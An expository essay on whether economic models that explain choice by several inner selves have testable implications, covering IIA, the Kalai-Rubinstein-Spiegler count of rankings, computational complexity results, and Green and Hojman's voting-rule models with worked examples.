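# Do Models of Choice with Several Selves Have Testable Implications?

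## Choice records, selves and what counts as a test

Economists usually assume that a person ranks the options and chooses the highest-ranked one available. Real choices do not always fit this assumption. For example, someone may pick chicken over steak and then, on hearing of a third dish, order the steak. One family of theories explains such behaviour by supposing that a person has several selves, each with its own ranking, and that the person's choice depends on how the selves resolve their disagreements. A self may represent a motive, such as greed or fairness, or the person in a certain mood. Economists have modelled the selves as voters, as players in a game and as officials who can each block a change.

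A theory that gives a person several selves may be flexible enough to fit any choices. Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002) pointed out in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales* that every possible set of choices can be explained if each occasion can have its own self. If a theory would have fitted whatever a person chose, its fit to their actual choices is no evidence for it. So for each model, it matters which choices would refute it.

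### Menus and choice functions

A *menu* is the set of options available on one occasion. Three options, x, y and z, give four menus with more than one option: the pairs {x, y}, {y, z} and {x, z}, and the full menu {x, y, z}. A *choice function* records exactly one chosen option for every menu. A *choice correspondence* may give several acceptable options for a menu, as when a person would take either tea or coffee. Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, interpret the acceptable options as those the person would choose under circumstances that the model leaves out, such as different orders in which a shop might display its goods.

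A choice function satisfies *independence of irrelevant alternatives* (IIA) if removing unchosen options from a menu never changes what a person chooses from it. Giarlotta, Petralia and Watson (2022), in *Bounded rationality is rare*, call this condition property α. The diner above violates IIA. In the version that Kalai and colleagues retell from Luce and Raiffa, the diner chooses steak from a menu of steak, chicken and frog's legs, but chicken when only steak and chicken are available. The diner may have a good reason, since a cook who serves frog's legs probably knows how to cook steak. The choices still violate IIA because the record includes only the dishes available and the one chosen, not what the diner infers about the cook.

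IIA matters because a choice function comes from one ranking exactly when it satisfies IIA, a theorem that *Irrational Random Utility Models* (2024) credits to Sen (1971). Half of the proof is immediate, because if a person always takes the highest-ranked option, the best option in a large menu is still the best after some of the others are removed.

For the other half, we start from a choice function that satisfies IIA and put x above y if the person takes x from {x, y}. This gives a ranking unless there is a circle, such as x above y, y above z and z above x. But the person has to take something from {x, y, z}, and by IIA that option must also win both of its pairs. In a circle of three, every option loses one of its pairs, so no such circle can exist. Any longer circle would imply a circle of three, so the pairs form a ranking. By IIA, the option the person takes from any menu beats each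 of the others in a pair, so it is the highest-ranked option there.

Choice correspondences need a somewhat stronger condition, and the ranking may then contain ties. As Rubinstein and Salant state it, if menus A and B both contain options a and b, and a is acceptable in A while b is acceptable in B, then a must also be acceptable in B.

The proof uses the choice from {x, y, z}, but real data often lack some menus. De Clippel and Rozen (2021), in *Bounded rationality and limited data sets*, count 1,013 menus for ten options, far more than most experimenters could show any one person. Suppose an experimenter observes only the three pairs and finds a circle. The observed choices don't break IIA, because there is no larger menu to compare them with, but any choice from {x, y, z} would break it. De Clippel and Rozen therefore count a partial record as consistent with a theory only if some complete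 choice function that the theory allows agrees with the record on every observed menu.

### The 24 patterns for three options

With three options, each of the three pairs allows two choices and the full menu allows three, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 choice functions. Of the eight possible sets of choices from the pairs, six form a ranking and two form a circle. Each set can go with any of the three choices from the full menu, so eighteen choice functions have a ranking and six have a circle. The eighteen divide evenly according to whether the person chooses the top, middle or bottom option from the full menu. Green and Hojman (2015), in *Monotonic Aggregation of Preferences and the Rationalization of Choice Functions*, distinguish these three groups and the circles as four types. Here is one example of each.

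| Type | {x, y} | {y, z} | {x, z} | {x, y, z} | Number of this type |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One ranking | x | y | x | x | 6 |
| Cyclic | x | y | z | x | 6 |
| Second-place | x | y | x | y | 6 |
| Third-place | x | y | x | z | 6 |

Each type has six members because renaming three options turns any choice function into 3! = 6 different ones, counting the original. Giarlotta and colleagues prove that the number is n! for n options. So there are only four patterns, apart from the names of the options.

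A commuter has one ranking if she cycles when the bicycle works, otherwise takes the bus, and walks only when neither is possible. A handout on the website of the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, gives an example of cyclic choice in which an ice-cream customer prefers vanilla to chocolate, chocolate to strawberry and strawberry to vanilla. Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) fails whichever flavour this customer orders when the shop has all three.

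Second-place choice appears in Sen's example, mentioned by Kalai and colleagues, of a tea-party guest who always takes the second-largest slice of cake. From any two slices the guest takes the smaller, so the choices from pairs rank the small slice first, the medium one second and the large one last. But from all three, the guest takes the medium slice. The same pattern appears when people choose an intermediate option, which psychologists call the compromise effect. De Clippel and Eliaz, in *Reason-based choice*, count that effect among the most robust violations of rationality.

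A shopper makes a third-place choice if she would buy the blue jacket rather than the grey one, and either jacket rather than nothing, but buys nothing when the shop has both. Evidence for this type is thinner. Green and Hojman think that researchers have observed all four types, but they describe this one as more elusive than the rest and cite a single study for it, Redelmeier and Shafir (1995), *Medical decision making in situations that offer multiple alternatives*. Redelmeier and Shafir surveyed doctors by post, using two versions of medical scenarios, and concluded that extra options can lead people to choose something they would otherwise have declined.

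A survey of this design can show that some doctors break IIA, because a longer menu could never make an old option more popular if every doctor followed one ranking. But it cannot show which type those doctors belong to, because two versions of a scenario cover only two of the four menus. If a doctor would prescribe drug A rather than no drug, but prescribes nothing once drug B is also available, the full record could be third-place, second-place or cyclic, depending on the doctor's choices from the other two pairs. The finding is also now in some doubt. Collins, in *More options, more action*, reports a randomized trial from 2025 in which doctors who saw several alternatives in an alert were more likely to choose an alternative, the opposite of the earlier result.

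With four options there are six pairs, four menus of three and one menu of four, which gives 2⁶ × 3⁴ × 4 = 20,736 choice functions. Only 24 of these come from one ranking. Giarlotta and colleagues calculate that the share that fits one ranking drops from 25% with three options to about 0.12% with four. This share is the *permissiveness* of the one-ranking model. One can calculate the same share for any other model, or estimate it by simulating random choices if the full list is too long to check. A permissive model gets little credit for a good fit. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) makes the general point that a theory may fit because it rules out little, or because its predictions are precise and right.

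### The parts of a several-selves model

To predict choices, a model with several selves must specify which rankings a self may have, how many selves there are, and what *decision rule* turns their rankings into a choice from each menu. Informal accounts of inner conflict tend to leave out the decision rule, although the model's predictions depend heavily on it.

An example adapted from Green and Hojman shows how the same two selves can produce different patterns of choice. A person divides a dollar with somebody else and can keep all of it (x), 75 cents (y) or 50 cents (z). A selfish self ranks x above y above z, and a fair-minded self has the reverse ranking. If the selfish self decides everything, the person's choices fit one ranking. If the selfish self decides only the pairs, and from the full menu the person takes y, the option that neither self ranks last, the result is second-place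 choice. If the selfish self decides the pairs and the fair-minded self decides the full menu, the person takes z from all three, which is third-place choice. And if the fair-minded self decides the pair {x, z} and the selfish self decides everything else, the choices go in a circle.

All four types occur with the same two selves. The claim that people have a selfish side and a fair side is therefore compatible with any record of choices unless we specify how the two sides reach a decision.

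Limits on the selves can also produce testable implications. Suppose the options are cars, and every self prefers a safer car and a more economical one. Under the typical voting-like rule that Green and Hojman study, an option never loses by moving up in some self's ranking. The person will therefore never choose a car when the menu contains an otherwise identical one that is both safer and more economical. Restricting the number of selves is another limit of this kind, and a natural one for theories with two systems in the mind.

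### What a test can and cannot establish

A model *explains* a set of choices if some selves that it allows would produce exactly those choices. A *testable implication* is a conceivable pattern of choices that the model cannot explain. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020), in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, likewise call a theory falsifiable if there is at least one potential observation that it could not explain. Their example of a vacuous theory is that people maximize preferences that may change freely from menu to menu. *Choice and Market Design* (2021) uses a stricter definition, under which a theory is testable only if there is an effective procedure for deciding, from the data alone, whether it fits. The distinction hardly matters with 24 cases, which anyone can check by hand, but it can matter a good deal with ten options.

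De Clippel and Rozen conclude that a theory's testable implications depend only on the set of choice functions it can generate. One theorist may propose that people consult a ranking, and another that they follow some unknown procedure that satisfies IIA. By the theorem above, both proposals allow the same six choice functions for three options, so no record of choices from menus could distinguish between them.

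A model can therefore pass its test even if its selves are not psychologically real. Rubinstein and Salant imagine a person who, through some fault in their "operating system", always does what makes them least happy. This person's choices satisfy IIA, and the ranking that explains them is the reverse of the person's true ranking. A real self can also leave no trace in the choices, as the fair-minded self does in the dollar example when the selfish self decides everything.

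If a person has a single ranking, it can be recovered from their choices, because no two rankings produce the same choice function. In more complicated models, the selves often cannot be recovered. Akgün and Gerasimou (2026), in *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice*, take the cyclic record in the table above and look for every way to explain it by shortlisting, a model in which a person uses one criterion to eliminate options and another to choose among the survivors. They find 12 pairs of criteria that explain the record. They also find 11 explanations in a model of limited attention, where the person has a single ranking but fails to notice some of the options. So a cycle in somebody's choices refutes the standard theory without establishing that the person has more than one self.

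Different sets of selves can fit the same choices but give different answers about what would be good for the person. In *Choice, Rationality and Welfare Measurement*, Green and Hojman therefore consider every set of conflicting preferences that fits the choices and compute bounds on how much better or worse off a change would leave the person.

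## A different self for each menu

The most permissive model with several selves lets any self decide any menu. Kalai and colleagues give the person K rankings, one for each self, and require only that, for every menu, at least one ranking puts the person's choice above all the other available options. A selfish self may decide {x, y} and a fair-minded self {y, z}, and the model gives no reason for the difference.

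Kalai and colleagues suggest that a menu may carry information, as when a diner learns something about the cook from seeing frog's legs on it. The diner then uses one ranking in restaurants that serve frog's legs and another elsewhere. On this interpretation, the diner sorts menus into groups, and each group is like a state of the world with its own best ranking of dishes. But the formal model does not require the menus in a group to have anything in common.

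### How many rankings explain everything

N rankings are enough to explain any choice function over N options. Each option gets one ranking, with that option at the top and the rest in any order. Whichever option the person chooses from a menu, the ranking with that option at the top explains the choice.

In fact N − 1 rankings are enough. We pick an option b that the person does not take from the full menu. For each of the other options, we write a ranking with that option first and b second. If the person takes some option a other than b from a menu, the ranking headed by a explains the choice. If the person takes b, the menu is not the full one, so it lacks at least one option. In the ranking headed by a missing option, b is the highest option available.

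With three options, this method gives two opposite rankings with b in the middle. Suppose a person's choices from pairs rank x above y above z, but the person takes z from the full menu (third-place choice). If b is y, the rankings are x-y-z, which explains the choices from pairs, and z-y-x, which explains the choice from the full menu. The same two rankings explain a cycle in which the person takes x over y, y over z, z over x, and x from all three, because z-y-x explains the choice of z over x. If the person takes the middle option y from the full menu (second-place choice), b has to be x or z. If b is x, the rankings are y-x-z and z-x-y. The reason x is chosen over y is z-x-y, and y-x-z explains the other choices.

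So two selves explain all 24 choice functions for three options, and an experimenter learns nothing from finding that two selves fit someone's choices among three options.

Restricting the rankings does not make a model testable if the person can still switch freely between them. Petralia (2026), in *A measure of choice irrationality based on opposite judgements*, derives all of a person's rankings from one true preference. Each additional ranking moves some number of the person's favourite options to the bottom, in reverse order. In one example, a dieter ranks yogurt above sorbet above ice cream and follows this ranking when only two of them are in the refrigerator. When all three are available, the dieter is tempted, moves yogurt to the bottom of the ranking and takes the sorbet.

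Although a single preference fixes all the rankings, they can explain any choices at all, because every option heads one of them. Setting aside no options leaves yogurt on top, setting aside one leaves sorbet on top, and setting aside two leaves ice cream on top. Petralia proves that this holds for any number of options and any true preference.

### What two selves cannot explain with four options

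The model becomes testable if we fix the number of rankings in advance and offer enough options. With four options, three rankings can explain any pattern of choices, but two cannot. Suppose the person takes 1 from the full menu {1, 2, 3, 4}. One ranking, P, must have 1 at the top, so the other, Q, has to explain every choice of something else from a menu containing 1. Suppose also that the person takes 2 from {1, 2, 3}, 3 from {1, 3, 4} and 4 from {1, 2, 4}. Then Q would have to put 2 above 3, 3 above 4 and 4 above 2, which is impossible. These four choices refute the two-ranking model whatever the person takes from other menus.

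Only one other pattern of choices refutes the model, if we ignore how the options are named. Suppose again that the person takes 1 from the full menu, 2 from {1, 2, 3} and 3 from {1, 3, 4}, so that Q must put 2 above 3 above 4. If the person also takes 3 from {2, 3, 4}, Q cannot explain that choice, so P must put 3 above 4. Both rankings then have 3 above 4, so a choice of 4 from {3, 4} refutes the model.

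These two patterns and their renamings cover 3,072 of the 20,736 choice functions for four options. Two selves explain the other 17,664, or about 85% of the total, whereas a single ranking explains hardly any.

### The smallest number of rankings

Some number of rankings can always explain a choice function, so Kalai and colleagues look for the smallest number that does. They consider the explanation less meaningful the larger this number is. If it is one, the person is rational in the economist's usual sense.

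For the frog's legs dinner the number is two, because the diner violates IIA and the two rankings described above are enough.

The number is also two for a person who acts morally until it costs too much. Suppose a donor has $100 and may be able to give $90, $50 or nothing. She makes the largest gift on offer if it leaves her at least $30, and otherwise keeps as much as she can. Given a choice between $50 and nothing, she gives $50. If $90 is also possible, the largest gift would leave her only $10, so she gives nothing. This is second-place choice, because her choices from pairs rank $50 first, nothing second and $90 third. *A Model of Justification* (Ridout, 2020) describes a stylized version of a real fundraising result in which people give a small amount when that is the only gift on offer, but nothing when a large gift is also on offer.

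A small change to this procedure brings the number down to one. Suppose the donor takes the most moral option if it is moral enough, and otherwise does what is best for herself. She still has two motives, but her choices follow a single ranking, which lists the options that are moral enough first, in order of morality, and then the rest in order of self-interest. So the number depends only on the pattern of choices and can be smaller than the number of motives behind them.

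In another example, a recruiting officer finds the field with the most applicants and hires the best applicant in it. If each field has at least two possible candidates, the minimum number of rankings needed equals the number of fields. One ranking for each field is enough, with the candidates from that field moved to the top. Fewer are not enough. Suppose a pool contains the best economist, the best historian and the best chemist. If a weaker economist joins, the officer hires the best economist. If a weaker historian or chemist joins instead, the officer hires the best historian or the best chemist. All three resulting pools contain the same three top candidates, but each leads to a different hire, so no ranking can explain more than one of these hires.

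### Always taking the second best

The people in the examples so far switch between rankings, so we would expect a few rankings to explain their choices. Kalai and colleagues also examine two rules that involve no switching, one of which is to take the second-best option from every menu, as Sen's tea-party guest does with slices of cake. They also mention McFadden's observation that people tend to order the second-cheapest wine on the list. Explaining second-best choices among N options takes log₂ N rankings, rounded up to a whole number.

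For four options, numbered from best to worst, the two rankings 2-1-4-3 and 3-4-1-2 are enough (log₂ 4 = 2). The table shows how they cover all eleven menus.

| Does the menu contain 1 and 2? | Menus and second-best options | Ranking that explains the choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both | 2 from {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3}, {1, 2, 4} and {1, 2, 3, 4} | 2-1-4-3 |
| Neither | 4 from {3, 4} | 2-1-4-3 |
| Only one of them | 3 from {1, 3}, {2, 3}, {1, 3, 4} and {2, 3, 4}; 4 from {1, 4} and {2, 4} | 3-4-1-2 |

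If both 1 and 2 are available, the second best is 2, which heads the ranking 2-1-4-3. If only one of them is available, it is the best option on the menu, so the second best is 3 if it is available and 4 otherwise, which is also the top available option in the ranking 3-4-1-2.

The same construction works whenever the number of options doubles. We split the options into a better half and a worse half and reuse the rankings that already work within each half. One new ranking handles menus with exactly one option from the better half. So the construction uses three rankings for eight options and ten for a thousand.

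To show that fewer rankings are not enough, Kalai and colleagues look at which rankings put each other option x above the worst option, z. Some ranking must put z above x, because the person takes z from {x, z}. Two options x and y, with x better than y, also cannot be above z in exactly the same rankings. The person takes y from {x, y, z}, so some ranking must put y above both x and z. If x and y were above z in the same rankings, this ranking would put x between y and z. Kalai and colleagues show that x can always be moved below z in such a ranking and the rankings will still explain every choice, so we may assume that no ranking has this order. Each of the N − 1 options other than z therefore has a different set of rankings that put it above z, and none of these sets contains all K rankings. There are 2ᴷ − 1 such sets, so N can be at most 2ᴷ.

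The cake-eater probably wants a large slice without looking greedy, and the wine-drinker may suspect that the cheapest bottle is undrinkable. Neither motive resembles the ranking 2-1-4-3, which swaps the members of each pair only to make the arithmetic work. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their method is quite far from the intuitive explanations, because it uses only the choices and no information about what the options are.

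### Always taking the median

Under the other rule, the median rule, a voter arranges the candidates from left to right and always votes for the one in the middle. Kalai and colleagues define the rule only for menus with an odd number of candidates. They prove that the rule needs more than N − 6√N rankings and at most N − √N + 1. With 100 candidates, it needs between 41 and 91 rankings, whereas the second-best rule needs seven. With 10,000 candidates, the median rule needs more than 9,400 and the second-best rule needs 14.

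The upper bound comes from a saving like the one in the N − 1 proof. With 100 candidates, we write 91 rankings, each headed by a different candidate from 10 to 100. The nine leftmost candidates head no ranking, but we put each of them second in ten rankings. If one of these nine is the median of a menu, at most eight candidates on the menu are further left, so at most eight are further right. At least two of that candidate's ten rankings are therefore headed by someone who is not on the menu, and in those rankings the median candidate is the highest available.

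For the lower bound, suppose 9,400 rankings were enough for 10,000 candidates. Kalai and colleagues first show that the candidates who top the rankings can be assumed to form a block of neighbours on the left-right scale. This leaves at least 600 candidates outside the block, with at least 300 on one side. Take the hundred on that side who are closest to the block. Each ranking has one favourite among the hundred, so some candidate z is the favourite in at most 94 rankings. Now build a menu from the hundred, the top candidates of those 94 rankings, and enough other candidates to put z in the middle. No ranking explains a vote for z, because the rankings that favour z among the hundred place their top candidates above z, and every other ranking places another of the hundred above z.

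The model thus needs nearly as many selves as there are candidates to represent a rule that can be stated in one short sentence. In the 2001 version of the paper, Kalai and colleagues conclude that their model does not meaningfully explain the median rule. They suggest a better explanation, in which two opposed selves, one preferring the left and one the right, both influence every choice and the person balances them. Their model cannot represent this because it assigns each menu to a single self.

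### Almost every choice function needs the maximum

Kalai and colleagues prove that as the number of alternatives, N, grows, the proportion of choice functions that need fewer than N − 1 rankings tends to zero. So if a person chose at random from every menu, explaining their choices would almost certainly take at least N − 1 rankings when N is large.

Suppose, for example, that 18 rankings explain somebody's choices over 20 options. We can assume that each ranking has a different option at the top. If two share a top option, we can move it to the bottom of one of them, because the other still explains every choice of that option. Two options, a and b, are then not at the top of any ranking. Some rankings have a above b, and the rest have b above a. One of these groups contains at most nine rankings, and we label the options so that it is the group with a above b.

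The person cannot choose a from any menu that contains a, b and the top option of each ranking in this small group, because each ranking in the group has its own top option on the menu and all the other rankings put b above a. There are at least 2⁹ = 512 such menus. Somebody who chooses at random avoids a on any one of them with probability at most 19/20, and on all 512 with probability at most about four in a trillion. There are at most about 420 million ways to pick a, b and the small group. Multiplying the two figures gives less than 0.2%, so more than 99.8% of all choice functions over 20 options need the full 19 rankings. As N grows, the number of menus on which the person must avoid a grows exponentially, so the probability that fewer than the full number of rankings is enough falls toward zero.

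The proof shows that such choice functions exist but doesn't construct one. Kalai and colleagues say it is quite hard to construct one for an arbitrary number of options. In an earlier version of the paper, they used projective geometry to do it when the number of options is 7, 13 or any other number of the form p² + p + 1, where p is prime.

The theorem concerns large N, and small cases look different. With three options, 18 of the 24 choice functions need the maximum number of rankings, which is two. With four options, the maximum is three, and only about 15% of choice functions need that many.

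The number of rankings needed to explain someone's choices is more informative as a measure of complexity when it is low. If two rankings are enough to explain a person's complete record over 20 options, the person is almost certainly choosing systematically, because random choice would practically never give such a low number. A number near the maximum is much harder to interpret, since it could come from noise or from a simple rule such as taking the median.

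Petralia's model gives a rival measure with the same difficulty. For each preference the person might truly have, he takes the largest number of favourite options they would have set aside on any one occasion. His index is the smallest of these numbers. The dieter who takes the sorbet scores one, the lowest possible score for somebody who violates IIA. But Petralia proves that almost all choice functions get the highest possible score.

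### Objections to the number

Kalai and colleagues call their own approach crude. They point out that the dinner example appeals to us partly because it has a simple rule for when each ranking applies. The diner uses one ranking if frog's legs are on the menu and the other if not. The number of rankings does not reflect this simplicity, since a person who switched between the same two rankings with no discernible pattern could also have a count of two. Kalai and colleagues call for more research on "structured" versions of the model, and some later theories of two selves do specify which self decides when.

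In one structured version, from a doctoral thesis by Petralia, the most salient option on a menu determines which ranking the person uses. In the dinner example, that option would be frog's legs. The model can explain any behaviour unless the options can be ranked by salience. With that restriction it is testable, and numerical estimates indicate that it rules out a great deal of possible behaviour.

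The number also depends only on the choices. Kalai and colleagues agree with Sen that if we know our description of the options omits a motive, we should correct the description. Once we know that the tea-party guest doesn't want to look greedy, we should describe each option as a slice of cake together with the impression that taking it would make. The guest may then have a single ranking of these fuller options. In that case, Kalai and colleagues would reject an explanation by several rankings even if the number was low. They defend the number mainly for cases where we know only the choices.

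The number of rankings also does not measure how often a person departs from a single ranking. Someone who follows one ranking of four options except on one menu needs two rankings, and so does someone who always chooses the second-best option from each menu. But only one of the first person's eleven choices would have to change to fit a single ranking, compared with at least four of the second person's. Akgün and Gerasimou use this kind of score, the number of choices that would have to change, to measure how far a person's choices are from any given model. The score goes back to Houtman and Maks (1985). Carpentiere, Giarlotta and Watson (2023), in *A rational measure of irrationality*, also measure the distance between a person's choices and rational behaviour instead of counting rankings. Another approach is to count violations of IIA. Alcantud, Cantone and colleagues (2022), in *Rationalization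 of indecisive choice behavior by majoritarian ballots*, attribute this approach to Ambrus and Rozen.

Ridout argues that the 2002 model has no empirical content and that the only way to reject it is to show that it needs an implausibly large number of rankings. If fairly reasonable people make choices that only an absurd number of rankings could explain, she thinks we should probably look for a different model. The median voter is one such case. But "implausibly large" has no agreed threshold, and with three options the model never needs more than two rankings. To test the model, a researcher has to set a maximum number of rankings before looking at the choices, and offer at least two more options than that maximum.

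### Finding the smallest number

Even with a limit fixed in advance, checking whether a record satisfies it can be very hard. Testing for one ranking is easy. The obvious way to test for more is to try every combination, but ten options have about 3.6 million rankings and therefore more than six trillion pairs.

Apesteguia and Ballester (2010), in *The Computational Complexity of Rationalizing Behavior*, showed that finding the smallest number of selves is *NP-complete* when the record may cover any collection of menus. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem is easy to check, but every known method of finding one can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. A fast method that always works for one NP-complete problem would give fast methods for all of them, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

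The proof, in Apesteguia and Ballester's 2007 working paper *On the Complexity of Rationalizing Behavior*, translates a known NP-complete problem into a problem about choices. The NP-complete problem is like that of a host who wants to split guests into as few groups as possible, so that everyone in a group already knows everyone else. For each guest, we write a menu that contains that guest, everyone the guest does not know, and a filler option. The person whose choices we record always picks the guest for whom we wrote the menu.

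If Ann and Bob are strangers, Ann's menu contains Bob and Bob's contains Ann. No single ranking can explain both choices, because it would have to place Ann above Bob and Bob above Ann. If a group of guests all know each other, one ranking with the whole group at the top explains all their menus. The smallest number of rankings therefore equals the smallest number of such groups, so a quick way to find that number of rankings would also solve the host's problem.

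Demuynck (2011), in *The computational complexity of rationalizing boundedly rational choice behavior*, proved that even deciding whether two rankings are enough is NP-complete. An earlier version, *The computational complexity of boundedly rational choice behavior* (Demuynck 2010), points out that while a simple condition, IIA, identifies the records of choices that fit one ranking, no condition that a computer could always check quickly does the same for two or more, unless all NP-complete problems can be solved quickly.

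The results depend on which menus the researcher observes. Apesteguia and Ballester show that when the record contains a single choice from every possible menu, even trying every combination takes time that grows only somewhat faster than a polynomial in the size of the record. This has limited practical use, because most experimenters could not collect a complete record for even ten options.

The difficulty is manageable for records of the size that experiments usually produce. NP-completeness concerns the worst cases as problems grow, and Demuynck reports that standard integer-programming software performs reasonably well on small and moderate problems. The software searches for zeros and ones that encode which option each ranking puts above which, and which ranking explains the choice from each menu. Akgün and Gerasimou applied related search methods to shortlisting and limited attention,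 two other models that are hard to test, and analysed experiments with four and five options within a few hours on an ordinary laptop.

Demuynck also used his method to see how often random choices would violate a limit on the number of rankings. He simulated records with six options and only six menus, and varied the probability that each option appeared on a menu. The table gives the percentage of random records that the model could not explain.

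| Probability that an option is on a menu | One ranking | Two rankings | Three rankings | Four rankings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 99.8 | 77.4 | 15.7 | 0.2 |
| 60% | 98.6 | 32.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| 40% | 83.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 20% | 43.4 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Two rankings can explain almost anything when menus are small, but they fail to explain most random records when menus are large, so a good fit with large menus is some evidence that the person's choices are systematic. Allowing a third ranking removes most of the test's power even with large menus. An experimenter who wants to test whether somebody has two selves of this kind should therefore use a few large menus rather than many pairs.

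## Selves who vote under a fixed rule

The model of Kalai and colleagues can explain any pattern of choices because any self may decide any menu. A natural remedy is to fix the decision rule before looking at the choices. Every self then votes on every menu, with a strength that stays the same across menus, and the rule determines the winner. Green and Hojman studied models of this kind and found that the remedy usually fails, because for almost every rule of the type they consider, each choice function has some collection of selves that produces it.

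### How the selves vote

Green and Hojman give each self a ranking and a weight, and the weights add up to one. A weight represents the strength of a motive, so a self with weight 0.4 has as much influence as four out of ten equal voters.

The rule must satisfy three conditions. The main one is monotonicity, under which a chosen option stays chosen if it moves up in some self's ranking. Suppose a self with weight 2/3 has the ranking x-y-z, a self with weight 1/3 has the ranking z-y-x, and the person chooses y from all three. If half of the second self's weight moves to the ranking y-z-x, which differs from z-y-x only in that y is higher, the person must still choose y. The other two conditions are that the rule ignores the names of the options and that a tiny change in the weights doesn't change the choice unless two options were almost tied.

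Green and Hojman prove that every rule of this kind can be described as giving each option on a menu a score and choosing the option with the highest score. An option's score depends only on the total weight of the selves who rank it first among the available options, the total weight of those who rank it first or second, and so on. The score cannot fall when these weights rise. The simplest examples are *scoring rules*, which give an option a fixed number of points for each position. With three options, we can set the top position at 1 point and the bottom at 0, so scoring rules differ only in the points they give the middle position. *Plurality* gives it 0, so only first places count, and the *Borda rule* gives it half a point. With two options, all these rules amount to a majority vote.

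The person can violate independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) because the scores depend on the menu. Suppose instead that each self gave every option a number that stayed the same on all menus, and the person chose the option with the highest weighted total. Removing an option would not change the other totals, so the person would follow a single ranking however many selves there were, and could produce only six of the 24 patterns for three options. Under plurality, by contrast, when an option is removed, the selves who voted for it vote for their next choice on the menu.

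### Third-place choice by plurality

Suppose a self with weight 0.4 ranks the options z-x-y, one with weight 0.3 ranks them x-y-z, and another with weight 0.3 ranks them y-x-z. In the pair {x, y}, option x wins by 0.7 to 0.3. Both x and y beat z by 0.6 to 0.4, because only the first self prefers z. In pairwise choices, x therefore ranks first, y second and z third. But third-place choice occurs when all three are available, because z wins with 0.4 while the other two selves split their votes between x and y.

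The same three selves produce other types of choice if their weights change slightly. In each row of the table below, the choices from pairs still rank x above y above z.

| Weight on z-x-y | Weight on x-y-z | Weight on y-x-z | Choice from {x, y, z} | Type |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | x | One ranking |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | y | Second-place |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | z | Third-place |

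The person's choices can cycle only if the selves rank the options differently. For example, if selves with the rankings x-y-z, y-z-x and z-x-y have weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the person chooses x over y, y over z, and z over x, and chooses x when all three are available.

The vote splitting behind third-place choice is an old objection to plurality voting. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Voting paradoxes* traces it to 1770, when J. C. Borda criticised the way the French Academy of Science elected its members. In his example, five voters rank A above C above B, four rank B above C above A, and three rank C above B above A. A wins under plurality with five votes, although the other seven voters prefer both B and C to A. Borda proposed the rule now named after him, under which C wins.

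### Why almost every rule can explain everything

Green and Hojman's theorem covers any number of options. They start by giving equal weight to every possible ranking. Each option on a menu then occupies each position equally often, so all the options on every menu tie. They then change the weights slightly to break each tie in favour of the option the person actually chose. This works if we can adjust the result on each menu without disturbing the others, and Green and Hojman show that we can for almost every rule.

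With three options, we can do the proof by hand. Suppose there are 60 selves with one vote each, ten for each of the six rankings, and we want plurality voting to produce third-place choice. We first set the pairwise choices by changing one self's ranking from z-y-x to x-y-z. Now x beats y, y beats z, and x beats z, each by 31 votes to 29. On the full menu, x has 21 first places, y has 20 and z has 19, so at this point the person would choose x.

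We can change the choice from the full menu without affecting the pairs by using opposite rankings. A self with x-z-y and a self with y-z-x disagree about every pair, so their votes cancel. The same is true of z-x-y and y-x-z. We can therefore replace two selves of each of the first two kinds with two of each of the other two kinds, and every pair will still end at 31 to 29. x loses two first places, z gains two, and y has as many as before, so the person now takes z from the full menu.

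The same method can produce any of the 24 patterns. We start with a few selves whose votes give the choices we want from each pair, even if those choices form a cycle, and then exchange opposite rankings until the right option wins from the full menu.

With more options there are many more ties to break, but also many more rankings whose weights can be adjusted. Four options give 17 differences in score to control, because each of the six menus of two has one difference, each of the four menus of three has two, and the menu of four has three. There are 24 possible rankings, so 23 of the weights can vary freely. Having more free weights than differences does not guarantee that the weights can move every difference independently, but Green and Hojman prove that they can for almost every rule, even if the scores do not change smoothly with the weights.

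The mathematician Donald Saari had already proved the result for scoring rules. In his version, we may choose a different set of points for each menu. For almost all such choices, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, we can pick any ranking of the options for each menu, and some group of voters will produce all of these rankings at once. Green and Hojman extend this to rules that do not simply add up points, but they consider only which option wins.

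### The Borda rule

The exchange of opposite rankings has no effect under the Borda rule. Two selves with opposite rankings together give every option one point, as 1 + 0 for each end option and ½ + ½ for the middle one, so it makes no difference which option is in the middle. The result on the full menu depends only on the pairs, because an option's Borda score is half the sum of its vote shares in its two pairs.

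The Borda rule excludes third-place choice, however many selves vote. If x wins both of its pairs, its two vote shares add up to more than 1. If z loses both of its pairs, its shares add up to less than 1. Since z has a lower total than x, the person cannot choose z from the full menu. The other three types remain possible, so the rule permits 18 of the 24 patterns.

Green and Hojman show a similar result for larger menus, and for any rule whose scores increase with an option's vote shares in its pairs and treat those pairs alike. If one option on a menu beats every other option in pairs and another loses to every other, the person never chooses the one that loses. With six options, plurality can produce more than 10⁵⁰ times as many combinations of rankings across all menus as Borda can, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics.

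For three options, Borda is the only scoring rule that cannot explain everything. If we picked the points for the middle position at random between 0 and 1, the chance of getting exactly ½, Borda's value, would be zero. In this sense, "almost every" scoring rule can explain everything. No finite list of numbers can describe all the more general rules, so Green and Hojman use a technical extension of the same idea. But a theorem about almost every rule does not show how likely a theorist is to propose one of the exceptions, and Borda is one of the most familiar voting rules.

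A rule close to Borda can produce third-place choice, but only from selves who are almost evenly divided. If the middle position gets 0.6 points, weights of 0.46 on x-z-y, 0.46 on y-z-x and 0.08 on x-y-z produce it. Every pairwise vote is then 54 to 46, and z wins the full menu with 0.552 points against 0.54 for x. If the middle position gets 0.51 points, third-place choice requires every pairwise vote to be closer than 52 to 48. The theorem allows the selves to have any weights, so it covers delicate cases like these as well as robust ones, without distinguishing them.

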